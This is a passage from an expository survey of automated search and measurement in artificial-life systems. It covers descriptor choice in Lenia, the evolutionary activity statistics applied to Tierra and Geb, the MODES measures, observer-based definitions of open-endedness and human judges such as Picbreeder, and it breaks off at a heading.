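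Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration for Automated Discovery of Patterns in Morphogenetic Systems*, tested how much the choice of descriptor matters in Lenia. They ran each version of the search ten times. Each run had 5,000 rollouts, the first 1,000 of them random, and each rollout lasted 200 steps on a 256 by 256 grid. The search varied seven rule parameters and a small network that generated the starting pattern.

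One version used five hand-made measurements of the final picture:

- *mass*, the sum of all values divided by the number of sites
- *volume*, the share of sites that are active
- *density*, mass divided by volume
- *asymmetry*, the difference between the mass on the right and left of the line of travel, divided by the total
- *centredness*, the average of (1 − d/d_max)² over the pattern's mass, where d is the distance from its centre

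These measures would barely distinguish the round soliton from the chain. If both cover about 1,260 sites and are symmetrical about their line of travel, they have almost the same mass, volume and density, and both have an asymmetry of 0. Only their centredness differs, at about 0.86 for the round soliton and 0.70 for the chain.

Two other versions learned their descriptors with a variational autoencoder, which compressed each picture into eight numbers and kept the space of these encodings smooth and compact. In one, the researchers trained the autoencoder beforehand on 558 patterns, half from Chan's catalogue and half random. In the other, they started it with random settings and trained it every 100 rollouts on the patterns found so far, giving extra weight to recent ones. A fourth version used an untrained encoder, whose eight numbers had no useful meaning.

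Reinke and colleagues sorted the final patterns into dead, animal (a localised patch) and non-animal (usually a texture). To count as an animal, a connected patch had to contain at least 80% of the total mass and be present in both of the last two steps.

| Descriptor | Share of patterns that were animals | Variety of animals | Variety of non-animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained during the search | Highest, with the one below | High | High |
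| Autoencoder trained beforehand | Highest, with the one above | High | High |
| Five hand-made measurements | Next | Lower | High |
| Untrained encoder | Lowest, with random search | No better than random search | No better than random search |
| None (random search) | Lowest, with the untrained encoder | Low | Low |

The version that trained during the search did as well as the one trained beforehand on Chan's solitons, so it did not need a human-made collection to start from. Random search covered the widest range of parameters but found less varied patterns than the searches with useful descriptors, because many different settings in Lenia lead to much the same result.

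The learned descriptors suited animals because the autoencoder's eight numbers captured a pattern's general form but blurred its fine detail. Animals differ mostly in form, so their descriptors covered a large part of the space. Textures fill the whole grid and differ mostly in detail, so the search rarely chose goals in the small part of the space that their descriptors covered.

The hand-made measurements had the opposite bias, toward textures. The search drew goals for mass evenly between 0 and 1, but a soliton under Hamon and colleagues' mass limit has a value below 0.1. About nine goals in ten therefore specified more mass than any such soliton could have. Many goals were also impossible, since mass and volume determine density but the program chose all three independently. Given an impossible goal, the program still selected a stored pattern to vary, usually a texture.

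In a blog post on the work, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer add that the untrained encoder led the search towards finely striped patterns. They had not specified stripes, textures or animals in any of the versions.

The test of variety was somewhat biased towards the learned descriptors because it used similar ones itself. The researchers described every pattern by 13 numbers, divided each number into seven ranges, and counted how many of the 7^13 possible combinations of ranges contained at least one pattern. Five of the numbers were the hand-made measurements, and the other eight came from an autoencoder of the same design as those in the learned versions. This autoencoder was trained on far more patterns, but it too captured general form better than texture.

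A designer can describe a whole simulation run instead of a single pattern. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) used goal exploration in large Flow-Lenia worlds where many patterns interact. Their descriptors included the simulation's evolutionary activity, its compressibility, and its disorder at several scales. This search found significantly more varied dynamics than random search, including collective behaviour that searches for individual patterns had not captured.

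### Whose diversity

Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer argue in *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* that no single descriptor is the right choice, because what counts as interesting variety depends on the observer and the observer's purpose. For example, a biologist looking for artificial creatures and a designer looking for wallpaper could watch the same Lenia rollouts and want to collect different patterns.

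To test how much the choice of descriptor matters, the researchers ran goal exploration with five descriptors of eight numbers each. One described the frequencies in a texture, one the outline of a shape, and one the statistics Chan had used for Lenia. The other two came from autoencoders, one trained on whole pictures and the other on small patches. The researchers ran each search ten times, with 5,000 rollouts per run. They then measured the variety of the patterns each search found, using all five descriptors.

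Each search found patterns that varied greatly by its own descriptor but little by the other four. The clearest example came from the texture descriptor, which Etcheverry and colleagues had built to describe textures in general. The search that used it found only vertical stripes, at every possible spacing. The stripes fully satisfied the request for different frequencies, so this is specification gaming even though the search had no fitness function.

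Joining all the descriptors into one long list would cause problems. Forty numbers, each divided into 20 ranges, would give 20^40 boxes, and distances become less informative as the list grows. Using more than one descriptor can still help. In a 2016 maze experiment that Etcheverry and colleagues cite, Pugh and colleagues drove a search with two descriptors, one for a robot's position and one for its direction. This search was more likely to solve the maze than one with a single descriptor unsuited to the task.

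Etcheverry and colleagues' system, HOLMES, adds descriptors as the search goes on. It begins with one small autoencoder. When the autoencoder's reconstructions of pictures stop improving, the program freezes it and divides the patterns into two groups according to their encodings. Each group gets a new autoencoder, which can reuse its parent's features while learning what distinguishes the patterns in its own group. These groups can split in the same way. After 11 splits there were 23 autoencoders, and the search chose its goals using the 12 at the ends of branches.

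The features of an ordinary autoencoder trained throughout the search hardly changed after the first 200 patterns. HOLMES learned very different features in different branches, despite having less total capacity. Without the links between parent and child autoencoders in HOLMES, new autoencoders tended to fall back into the same biases.

The branches also let a user steer the search. After each split, the search pauses while the user looks at a few patterns from each group and scores the groups. The program then sets more of its goals in the groups with high scores. In the experiment, this took 11 interventions of about six clicks each, or roughly 66 clicks for 5,000 rollouts. Interactive evolution would require the user to make choices in every generation.

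The clicks came from a program that simulated a user who wanted either localised patterns or textures. The program scored each group by how many patterns of the wanted kind the group contained. A human evaluator helped choose the measure of variety. The outline descriptor matched the evaluator's judgement in 98% of comparisons for localised patterns, and Chan's statistics matched it in 92% for textures.

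By these measures, the search with a single autoencoder found many different localised patterns but little variety among textures. Without guidance, HOLMES found more variety than random search in both kinds of pattern, and guidance increased the variety of whichever kind the simulated user preferred. This is good evidence that a few clicks can steer the search towards either of two broad classes. Real users may have preferences that change as they watch, or that cut across the program's groups. A user who cares about how patterns move would have little information to choose by, because the system compares only the patterns' final pictures.

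Those pictures could not show some of the discoveries. The researchers extended an unguided run to 15,000 rollouts and found many of Chan's species, as well as solitons that emit smaller patterns. Chan's original paper had left open whether such solitons exist in ordinary two-dimensional Lenia. No descriptor included emission, so people had to recognise it by watching.

### Descriptors and goals in words

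A designer can often describe a difference in words without having a formula for it. CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned pictures, lets the designer use such descriptions by converting pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) describes an image-generation test in which each descriptor is a pair of opposed sentences. One pair describes a photo of a young child and a photo of an elderly person, and CLIP places each generated picture between the two. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of test. For Lenia, a designer could try "a round blob" and "a long chain", but CLIP may not place solitons sensibly because it was trained on captioned pictures.

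Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Expedition & Expansion*, use the full CLIP encoding as the descriptor, as the search system ASAL had done, and have another model write the goals. Their search space is Flow-Lenia with 235 parameters. Each rollout lasts 500 steps, and CLIP encodes the final picture. The search starts with 1,000 random finds and then mostly performs "expansions", which mutate a stored pattern and add the result to the archive. It chooses patterns with a probability proportional to:

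novelty^α

Novelty is the average distance to the ten nearest encodings, and α controls how strongly the search favours novel patterns. If one pattern is twice as novel as another, the search is twice as likely to choose it when α is 1, 16 times as likely when α is 4, and 512 times as likely when α is 9.

Every 50 iterations, the search makes an "expedition" instead. A vision-language model receives 25 pictures from the archive and the list of earlier goals, then describes a pattern that might exist but is not yet in the archive, such as a jellyfish with trailing tentacles or a yin-yang symbol with green dots. The program starts from the stored pattern nearest to that description and adjusts its parameters over 350 rounds of 16 candidates each to bring the picture's encoding closer to the description's.

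To check that the variety was not just a quirk of CLIP, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also measured it with DINO, a network that learned from pictures without captions. With α above 4, novelty search kept finding more variety when measured with CLIP but much less when measured with DINO. They call this novelty hacking. It resembles the endless stripes from the texture descriptor, except that it is hard to see which feature of CLIP the search is exploiting.

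With α at 4, expeditions increased variety by both measures, especially DINO's, while variety under novelty search alone levelled off after about 3,000 of its 10,000 iterations. Averaged over five runs, the patterns found by only 179 expeditions per run, together with those patterns' descendants, made up 42.2% of the final archive. If the search had chosen parents at random, the expected share would have been 4.64%. Patterns found at about the same times by ordinary mutation accounted for 3.45%. Many expeditions missed their goals but still found patterns that later mutations could build on.

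It is less clear that the language model produced the advantage over novelty search. Each expedition used 5,600 rollouts and took about three minutes, compared with about one second for an expansion, so the full method took roughly four times as long as novelty search over the same number of iterations. Novelty search levelled off early, which suggests that extra time alone would not have closed the gap. But the comparison included no expeditions towards random or fixed goals, which might have worked just as well. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also found that the model's goals hardly adapted to what the search had discovered, and that the model behaved more like a fixed list of suggestions.

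A model that writes goals can draw them from a narrow range of subjects. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 study of Lenia, found that the model Gemma-3 favoured terms from biology and cellular automata. Given "a pepperoni pizza", it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". The researchers suspect its training data linked pictures of Lenia with those subjects.

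CLIP and DINO also receive only one frame at a time. They might distinguish the round soliton from the chain, but they could not distinguish a travelling soliton from a motionless one with the same final shape. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues suggest using networks trained on video, so that differences in movement can count too.

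## Measuring whether a world keeps producing novelty

A search for variety can stop once it has filled an archive with different patterns. In an open-ended world, an observer who returned after a million steps would find new kinds of things, and would find more after another million. No single pattern can show this, so the criterion has to apply to a world's whole history, even though any rollout covers only the beginning.

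### Tierra

Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, is the usual starting point because it has no external fitness function. Ray put one hand-written program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer and let random errors alter the copies. When the memory filled, a routine deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Programs that copied themselves sooner left more descendants.

The parasites show how inhabitants can create new selection pressures. A program in Tierra finds code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions, which may lie inside a neighbour. Parasites of about 45 instructions could therefore use a host's copying code instead of carrying their own. They were shorter and so took less time to copy, but could not reproduce without hosts. As parasites spread, hosts that resisted them gained an advantage they would not have had earlier.

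It is less clear that this process would have continued forever in Tierra. Maley observes in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that the first parasites added a new way of living, but most later innovations drove earlier species extinct. Tierra had plenty of turnover but no real growth in diversity, and whether that counts as success depends on how a researcher measures it.

### Counting how long things last

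The best-known measure comes from Mark Bedau, who defined weak emergence, and Norman Packard, who evolved rules for density classification. They reasoned that random changes produce novelty all the time, but a useful innovation tends to persist. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component of a world. The researcher decides what a component is, for example a gene, a genotype or a family of species. The statistics are:

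aᵢ(t) = number of steps for which component i has existed so far, or 0 if it is now absent

D(t) = number of components present

mean activity = (sum of all aᵢ(t)) / D(t)

new activity = (sum of those aᵢ(t) that lie between a₀ and a₁) / D(t)

D is the world's diversity. The limits a₀ and a₁ mark out components that have lasted long enough to suggest they are useful but are still fairly new.

A component can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a control called a neutral shadow. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the original world, a randomly chosen organism correspondingly reproduces or dies in the shadow, which has the same mutation rate. Usefulness makes no difference in the shadow, so its activity shows how much persistence to expect from chance. Bedau and colleagues subtract this activity from the original world's, and use the age at which the two worlds' distributions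 cross to set a₀ and a₁.

They then sort worlds into three classes. In the first, the real world shows no more activity than its shadow. In the second, new activity continues but diversity and mean activity stay bounded. In the third, new activity continues and diversity grows without bound. "Unbounded" has a strict meaning here:

the limit of (highest value so far) / t, as t grows, is greater than 0

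Diversity that grows as the square root of time therefore counts as bounded, although it would eventually pass any number.

In this invented example, a researcher looks at four worlds at steps 1,000 and 2,000. New activity covers ages 40 to 60, and the figures leave out the shadow. In the turnover world, a new genotype replaces the oldest every 10 steps, so the ten ages are 10, 20 and so on up to 100.

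| World | Diversity | Mean activity | Median activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: the same ten genotypes throughout | 10, then 10 | 1,000, then 2,000 | 1,000, then 2,000 | 0 |
| Turnover: each genotype lasts 100 steps | 10, then 10 | 55, then 55 | 55, then 55 | 15 |
| Turnover, but one genotype never dies | 10, then 10 | 145, then 245 | 55, then 55 | 15 |
| Expansion: as turnover, with ever more genotypes | 100, then 200 | 55, then 55 | 55, then 55 | 15 |

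If these trends continue, the turnover world belongs in the second class and the expanding world in the third. The frozen world fits none of the three, and Skusa and Bedau later added an "uncreative" class for it. The world with one immortal genotype is awkward to classify because its mean activity rises for ever, although only one of its ten genotypes behaves differently from those in the turnover world.

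### How Tierra and its relatives scored

Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, a world in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. They varied the mutation rate, how often agents interact, and a tax on their resources. With almost no mutation, one genotype lasted indefinitely in both Echo and its shadow, so subtracting the shadow left nothing. With extreme mutation, nearly every child had a new genotype and good ones could not spread. At mutation rates in between, Echo showed bounded activity if agents interacted often and the tax was substantial, but it never reached the third class.

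Bedau and colleagues found that diversity rose over the long term in two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth, so they assumed instead that a family must have been well adapted to leave any fossils at all. The test was therefore not quite the same as the one they applied to Echo. They also acknowledge that more recent rocks supply more fossils, which exaggerates the rise.

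*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did no better than Echo. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had already compared the fossil record with two artificial systems, one of which, Evita, resembled Tierra, in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*. In 1998, Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system had unbounded activity, and said that building one was among the field's highest priorities.

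### Geb

Alastair Channon claimed to have done so in 2001. His system, Geb, is a 20-by-20 grid that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in the agent's genes and takes input from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front of it or kill it. Like Tierra, Geb has no external fitness function. Channon treated the growth rules that agents actually used as components, and ignored differences that rarely affected the resulting network.

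Channon's *Passing the ALife test* reports 20 runs. The one described in detail lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity was bounded because a small population of small networks can contain only a limited number of rules, but new activity continued and mean activity kept rising. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this combination in a footnote as another route to unbounded activity, but had never observed it. Seventeen of the runs followed this pattern. In two others the population almost died out, and in the last a mutation left the only species unable to reproduce.

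Channon did not regard this as conclusive and raised two objections to the test. The first is that a shadow drifts away from the world it is supposed to control for. After millions of steps, the real genes are probably close variants of one another, so a mutation in one is likely to produce another that works, which is not true of the scattered genes in the shadow. The second is that, if diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies, like the immortal genotype in the table, makes the mean rise for ever. Channon proposed using the median instead, but the difference between Geb's median and the drifting shadow's no longer clearly grew.

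Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, repaired both faults. Every thousand steps, the program records which components exist and then resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real population. The shadow therefore has only a thousand steps of random selection in which to diverge. Each component's counter now changes by:

(1 if present in the real run, otherwise 0) − (1 if present in the shadow, otherwise 0)

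A gene that survives 1,000 recordings in the real run and 900 in the shadow has a count of 100. A useless gene is equally likely to vanish from either, so its count fluctuates around zero. The lowest count in any of 20 new runs was above −30, so Channon treated counts above +30 as evidence of usefulness. Total, mean and median activity all kept rising in the typical runs, and new activity continued. Five of the 20 runs failed, three through near-extinction and two because the only species stopped reproducing.

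Stout and Spector then tried to produce false positives with the revised test by applying it to populations under random drift, evolution with a fixed fitness function, and evolution with fitness functions that changed at regular intervals. None of these systems passed, which is good evidence that the reset shadow removes spurious results, at least from systems of these kinds.

But Geb's result may still mean less than it seems to. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that the median has the same weakness as the mean if most components stop changing. Suppose six of the ten genotypes in the turnover world never died while the other four kept being replaced. Median activity would rise forever and new activity would continue, so the world would pass the test. Yet it might be a mostly stable ecosystem with some turnover, accumulating nothing new.

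Geb's evolved networks soon become too hard to understand for observation to show whether it keeps producing novelty, so Channon measured complexity by counting the growth rules that one agent uses. *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* reports that larger worlds produce more complex agents, but that complexity grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. If this continued, a world of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach about 53 active genes per agent, while a nematode worm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Channon still lists Geb as the only self-contained artificial system to pass the revised test. It appears never to stop adapting, but its agents would remain simple even in very large worlds.

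### Worlds built to pass

In 1999, Maley built the simplest worlds that might satisfy the activity test. All of them use a grid of 256 by 256 places and genotypes of 32 bits. In the first, species spread into empty places and mutate each time, with no selection. Diversity rises steadily, but it does the same in the shadow, so the control works. In the third, each place contains a fixed "host" and the evolving species are "parasites". A parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's, and a newcomer replaces its neighbour if it matches at least as well. Diversity and mean activity rise throughout, and new activity also rises.

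Maley concluded that this third world and a fourth, in which the hosts also evolve, had technically reached unbounded activity, but added that nobody would be satisfied with the third as an example of open-ended evolution. Its niches came from outside, and its products could never surprise anyone. Channon disputes even the technical result, because the third world had less new activity than its shadow, the fourth had lower mean activity than its shadow, and Maley stopped both before the grid filled up. Maley would reply to the last point that life on Earth has probably not filled its available space either, so the fair comparison is with the growth phase.

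Simple systems can also pass tests based on measures of complexity. Channon notes that Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure of complexity, and then showed that a trivial system met the definition. In 2019 Arend Hintze built a simple evolving program that satisfied the requirements researchers had proposed for open-endedness in general. Hintze concluded that definitions of complexity and diversity matter more than whether a system can run indefinitely. Designers can easily make some quantity grow forever, so the difficulty of a test that requires only endless growth depends on which quantity is chosen.

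People designed these systems to expose a weakness, unlike the exploits that a search program finds. A search that maximised the same measures would favour similar systems, and the designer would have to notice if it found one.

### The four measures of MODES

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four signs of it separately instead of giving a single verdict, so that a researcher can see which signs a change to a world affects. Their group includes Charles Ofria, who had struggled to stop Avida's organisms from gaming his test.

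They also replace the shadow, which is hard to build for many systems, with a persistence filter. A component counts only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. If F is the set of components that pass the filter at one check, the four measures are:

- *change*, the number of components in F that did not pass at the previous check
- *novelty*, the number in F that have never passed before
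- *complexity*, the largest number of useful sites in any genome in F, where a site is useful if removing it lowers fitness
- *ecology*, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is component c's share of F

Suppose genotypes A and B pass at the first check, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the third check, change is 1 because A did not pass at the second. Novelty is 0 because A had passed at the first. Ecology is 1 bit if A and C have equal shares, and about 0.47 bits if A has 90% and C has 10%.

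Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two systems they already understood. One was a standard model in which strings of 20 bits evolve and the value of each bit depends on three others. When they penalised strings for resembling one another, change and ecology rose but novelty at the end of the run did not, which suggests that the population was cycling through genotypes it had already found. Complexity rose to its maximum of 20 and stayed there.

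The other system was Avida. In a world that rewarded only fast copying, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as shorter code took over. In a world that also rewarded logical calculations, complexity was still rising at the end. Novelty declined gradually in Avida, probably because useful mutations became harder to find.

Channon objects that a component may persist through luck, and that the filter does not subtract what luck alone would produce. His objection is supported by a result in the bit-string model, where only a high mutation rate still produced novelty reliably at the end. Dolson and colleagues attribute this to random drift, which kept new lineages going long enough to pass the filter. They see some value in counting drift, since it is part of evolution. But a search that maximised novelty measured this way could do so just by raising the mutation rate.

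They also object to a common way of deciding whether a measure is bounded, which is to see if its graph levels off. They recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting curve has a limit. This is less subjective, but it is still an extrapolation.

### An observer who keeps learning

All these measures need a population of things that reproduce. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of outputs, called artifacts. The paper is mainly about AI that makes discoveries, but its definition also covers evolution.

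The artifacts are X₁, X₂ and so on. An observer looks at them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is novel if:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if:

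for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is learnable if seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier for the observer to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of engineering, who finds each design new and learns from it. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which finds every design new but learns nothing, or for a visitor from a far more advanced civilisation, who understands them all and finds nothing new. The choice of error measure reflects what the observer finds interesting, because an observer who ignores colour will make no mistakes about it. ASAL's open-endedness score uses a trained network as the observer.

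An observer can also watch for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for finite open-endedness, which lasts up to some horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of tasks in a simulated world. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off.

### Hard cases

A few very simple systems, each producing one number at a time, show where the measures differ. To apply activity statistics and MODES to them, we can treat each number as the only child of the one before.

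| System | Activity above the shadow | MODES novelty | Novel and learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number generator | None | Continues until numbers repeat | No, because it is not novel |
| Counter: 1, 2, 3, … | None | Continues for ever | Depends on the observer |
| Loop of a trillion numbers | None | Stops after one lap | Not once the observer knows the loop |
| Random walk | None | Continues, but ever more rarely | Yes, for a suitable observer |

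All four fail the activity-statistics test for the same reason. Each has a population of one, so the shadow, which selects at random, has only one candidate to choose from and matches the real system. The result is correct, but it follows only from the absence of selection in these systems.

The random-number generator and the counter both count as producing novelty under MODES, because every number has a descendant and so passes the filter. But both score 0 on complexity, because no number has a fitness and so none has any useful sites. They also score 0 on ecology, because only one component exists at a time. This is a practical reason to report all four measures and not to search for only one of them.

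The definition of Hughes and colleagues correctly excludes random numbers. An observer who has seen some of them can estimate how often each value occurs, but number 1,000 is then no harder to predict than number 100, so the system isn't novel. They also consider a television that shows noise and switches at intervals to an unrelated channel. Each change may seem new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

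Whether the counter is open-ended depends on the observer. An observer who has worked out the rule predicts every number exactly and finds nothing new. One who has watched until time t and always guesses that the last number will come up again has an error of T − t when predicting the number at time T. This error grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the counter is open-ended for that observer.

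A better observer does not always remove the problem, as the random walk shows. At every step, a coin toss moves a number up or down by one. The best prediction of any later position is the last position seen, and the average squared error is the number of steps between them:

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

When an observer who has seen the walk up to step t predicts its position at a later step T, the error grows as T moves further away and shrinks as the observer sees more steps. Both conditions hold for ever, although the coin tosses contain nothing to understand. The observer's predictions improve only because its information is more recent. An observer who predicted the direction of each step instead of the position would find the same walk as uninteresting as any random numbers.

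The loop raises a different difficulty, because no measure can detect it before the first lap ends. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres et al., 2025) proposes a measure, Ω, that adds up the lengths of the different cycles a system visits, weighted by how long it stays in each. A system that stays in a single cycle scores 0, however long the cycle is. That is the right score for the loop, but a researcher must first know that it is a loop. Every deterministic world on a finite grid must also repeat eventually, so calling one open-ended can only mean that it kept producing new things for as long as somebody watched.

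### The argument against fixed measures

Susan Stepney, one of the critics of the surprise test for emergence, and Simon Hickinbotham think the search for a measure is mistaken in principle.

1. Every measure relies on a model of the system, which specifies what things it contains and which of their properties matter.
2. An open-ended system will eventually produce something outside any such model.
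3. A fixed measure will then miss the very thing that makes the system open-ended.

Some researchers conclude that the field should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of trying to quantify it. A researcher may begin with general measures but will have to devise new ones to suit each system's innovations as they appear.

A distinction that Channon takes from Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues clarifies the second premise. They distinguish three kinds of novelty. A flipped bit in a genome is novelty within a model, while a new species changes the model itself. When solitary organisms begin to live as colonies, the kinds of thing that a model can contain have changed. A counter attached to every genotype would register the flipped bit directly, but it has no entry for a colony.

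Bedau and colleagues had recognised this weakness in 1998 and called it the emergence problem. They replied that a large innovation at one level usually leaves traces at others. A count of cell types, for example, would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life appeared, even if the researcher had no concept of a body. This answers the argument only in part, because a person would still have to find out what important change had caused the burst.

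Hughes and colleagues reply that the model does not have to stay fixed because the observer can learn, and their definition lets the observer's predictions change without limit. But they also require the measure of error to be fixed beforehand, without knowledge of the system, because an observer who could redefine the measure might find anything open-ended. So someone still has to decide which features of an artifact count. For example, an observer of Tierra who recorded only program lengths would notice that shorter programs had appeared, but not that they were parasites.

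*TerraLingua* (2026) accepts the criticism of fixed measures and instead uses a language model to describe the groups and customs it finds in a simulated world. The world's agents, which are also run by language models, gather food, reproduce and leave written documents behind. The describing model is separate from the agents and reads the records afterwards, so it doesn't affect the world. Its categories can grow with the material, but only to cover what it can recognise.

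The argument is strongest against using a measure to certify that a world is open-ended for all time, which no finite observation could do anyway. It is much weaker against using a measure to compare worlds, such as finding which of two produced more new genotypes in the first million steps. Dolson and colleagues intend their measures to be used this way, and a search program needs only such comparisons. However, the search will select worlds whose novelty the measure can count, and may discard one that has started to produce colonies if the measure can't count them.

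### Searching Flow-Lenia for active worlds

Michel and colleagues put such measures to work in Flow-Lenia, which conserves mass. In their version, the matter also carries part of the update rule with it, rather like genes. Random mutations alter these local rules, and when streams of matter with different rules meet, a mixing rule decides which one survives. They measured evolutionary activity with a formula that counts the spread of a rule rather than its age:

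EA = Σ (pᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t − 1))², counting only increases

Here pᵢ(t) is the share of all mass that carries local rule i at the t-th measurement. Maley had suggested counting growth for a similar reason, since a successful innovation that is soon replaced by something better never grows old. Squaring gives most weight to large, sudden rises, which random drift seldom produces, but it also makes the result depend on how often measurements are taken. A rule that goes from 10% to 30% of the mass between two measurements adds 0.04. If there is another measurement halfway, at 20%, the same rise adds only 0.02. Michel and colleagues got higher values with longer intervals, although their ranking of the mixing rules stayed the same.

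That ranking depends heavily on the choice of component. Mixing rules that kept local rules intact produced plenty of activity, while those that averaged local rules produced almost none, because averaging left nearly every site with a slightly different rule and the formula treats rules as the same only if they are identical. A formula that grouped similar rules might have given these worlds a different score.

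For the search, Michel and colleagues combined this activity with the size of a compressed video of the run and the disorder of the matter at five scales. Their goal exploration aimed for combinations of these seven numbers from across the whole range, including low values, instead of maximising any of them. This avoids favouring visual noise, which a search for the largest video file would tend to find because noise compresses badly.

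Each world was a grid of 256 by 256 sites that ran for 10,000 steps. Dividing each of the seven measures into five ranges gave 78,125 possible combinations, though many may be unattainable. The search reached 576 of them, compared with 205 for random search. The videos showed large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones, dense clusters like bacterial colonies, and worlds where a single rule took over. From watching them, Michel and colleagues thought that the most interesting worlds had balanced values rather than an extreme value on any one measure. The measures helped them find candidates, but they still relied on their own judgement to decide which were interesting.

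They then tested how well the measures work in larger worlds. They chose 40 varied worlds from the archive and reran each at every combination of six sizes and seven lengths, for a total of 1,680 runs. The largest grid was 36 times the area of the original, and the longest run had 320,000 steps. Total activity and video size grew with both size and length, which was almost inevitable. Activity per unit of mass and per step generally fell, so comparing raw totals would have overstated what the larger worlds had gained. The measures of disorder at the coarsest scales became nearly the same for every world and could no longer be used to tell worlds apart.

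Activity rose fast at first and much more slowly later. Many worlds began with rapid change, settled into large stable patterns, and, if the run was long enough, broke up again into small fast-moving pieces. A search that stopped at 10,000 steps could therefore end with a world in any of these stages. On the largest grids, some patterns grew bigger than an entire world of the original size, although none of the measures targeted this. Even 320,000 steps may not have been enough for these worlds to settle, so the giant patterns could be a lasting feature or a long early stage.

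## People and trained models as judges

Michel and colleagues still had to watch their videos to decide which Flow-Lenia worlds were interesting. A designer can move that judgement into the search by letting a person choose which candidates reproduce, so nobody has to express the target as a formula. People judge slowly, so some researchers use trained neural networks instead.

### Selection by people

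Picbreeder, the website that supplied Woolley and Stanley's target images, ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor began with random pictures or branched from one that somebody else had published. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, each drawn by its own small network. The visitor selected one or more, and the program mutated or combined their networks to draw the next 15. Visitors could also adjust the strength of the mutations and publish the pictures they liked.

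Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues analysed the ancestry of 9,758 published pictures (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). One line of descent runs from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, and someone looking for a car would have had no reason to keep the face.

In most earlier tools of this kind, one person did all the selecting, and the search ended when that person grew tired. Picbreeder divided the selecting among its visitors, each of whom could start where another had stopped. Half of its sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, although the longest ran to 765.

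People were more directly involved in the search for Lenia's solitons. Chan ran random patches until something held together, then cut it out and saved it. Chan also changed the parameters of known solitons until they died or turned into something new. Other patterns were edited by hand, for example by flipping one side, and Chan then adjusted the parameters until the result was stable. Temporarily raising the growth rate could stretch long chains.

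Chan selected for survival, long-term stability, aesthetic appeal and novelty. A program can check survival and, in part, long-term stability. Chan tried an automatic sweep through the parameters, but found it ineffective without some form of pattern recognition and used it only in simple cases. Interactive work was therefore the main source of the more than 400 species in the catalogue.

### Cost, fatigue and taste

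Hamon and colleagues' guided search for moving solitons used about 117,000 rollouts. Watching each one for ten seconds would take one person 325 hours. Human selection therefore needs either many people or far fewer candidates.

Taste also affects what a search keeps. One prolific Picbreeder user concentrated on clean shapes and straight lines, while others looked for insects or faces. These differences help on a shared website because each person preserves stepping stones that others would discard. The Lenia catalogue depended much more on one person's taste, so although it shows patterns that Lenia can produce, it is poor evidence of how common they are.

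Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros have argued that judgements of open-endedness are unavoidably subjective. Somebody has to decide which new things are interesting, and a formula only moves that decision to whoever writes it. Kumar, Lu and colleagues, including Stanley, accept this point in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). They describe their method as using a trained network instead of an observer to make the subjective judgement.

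When a criterion is subjective, researchers can at least measure how far observers agree. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed each of 2,500 pairs of everyday photographs to five people and asked which picture was more interesting to them. At least four of the five agreed on 56.3% of the pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. People therefore share some of their taste, which gives an automatic judge something to match, but many pairs have no clear winner.

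### ASAL

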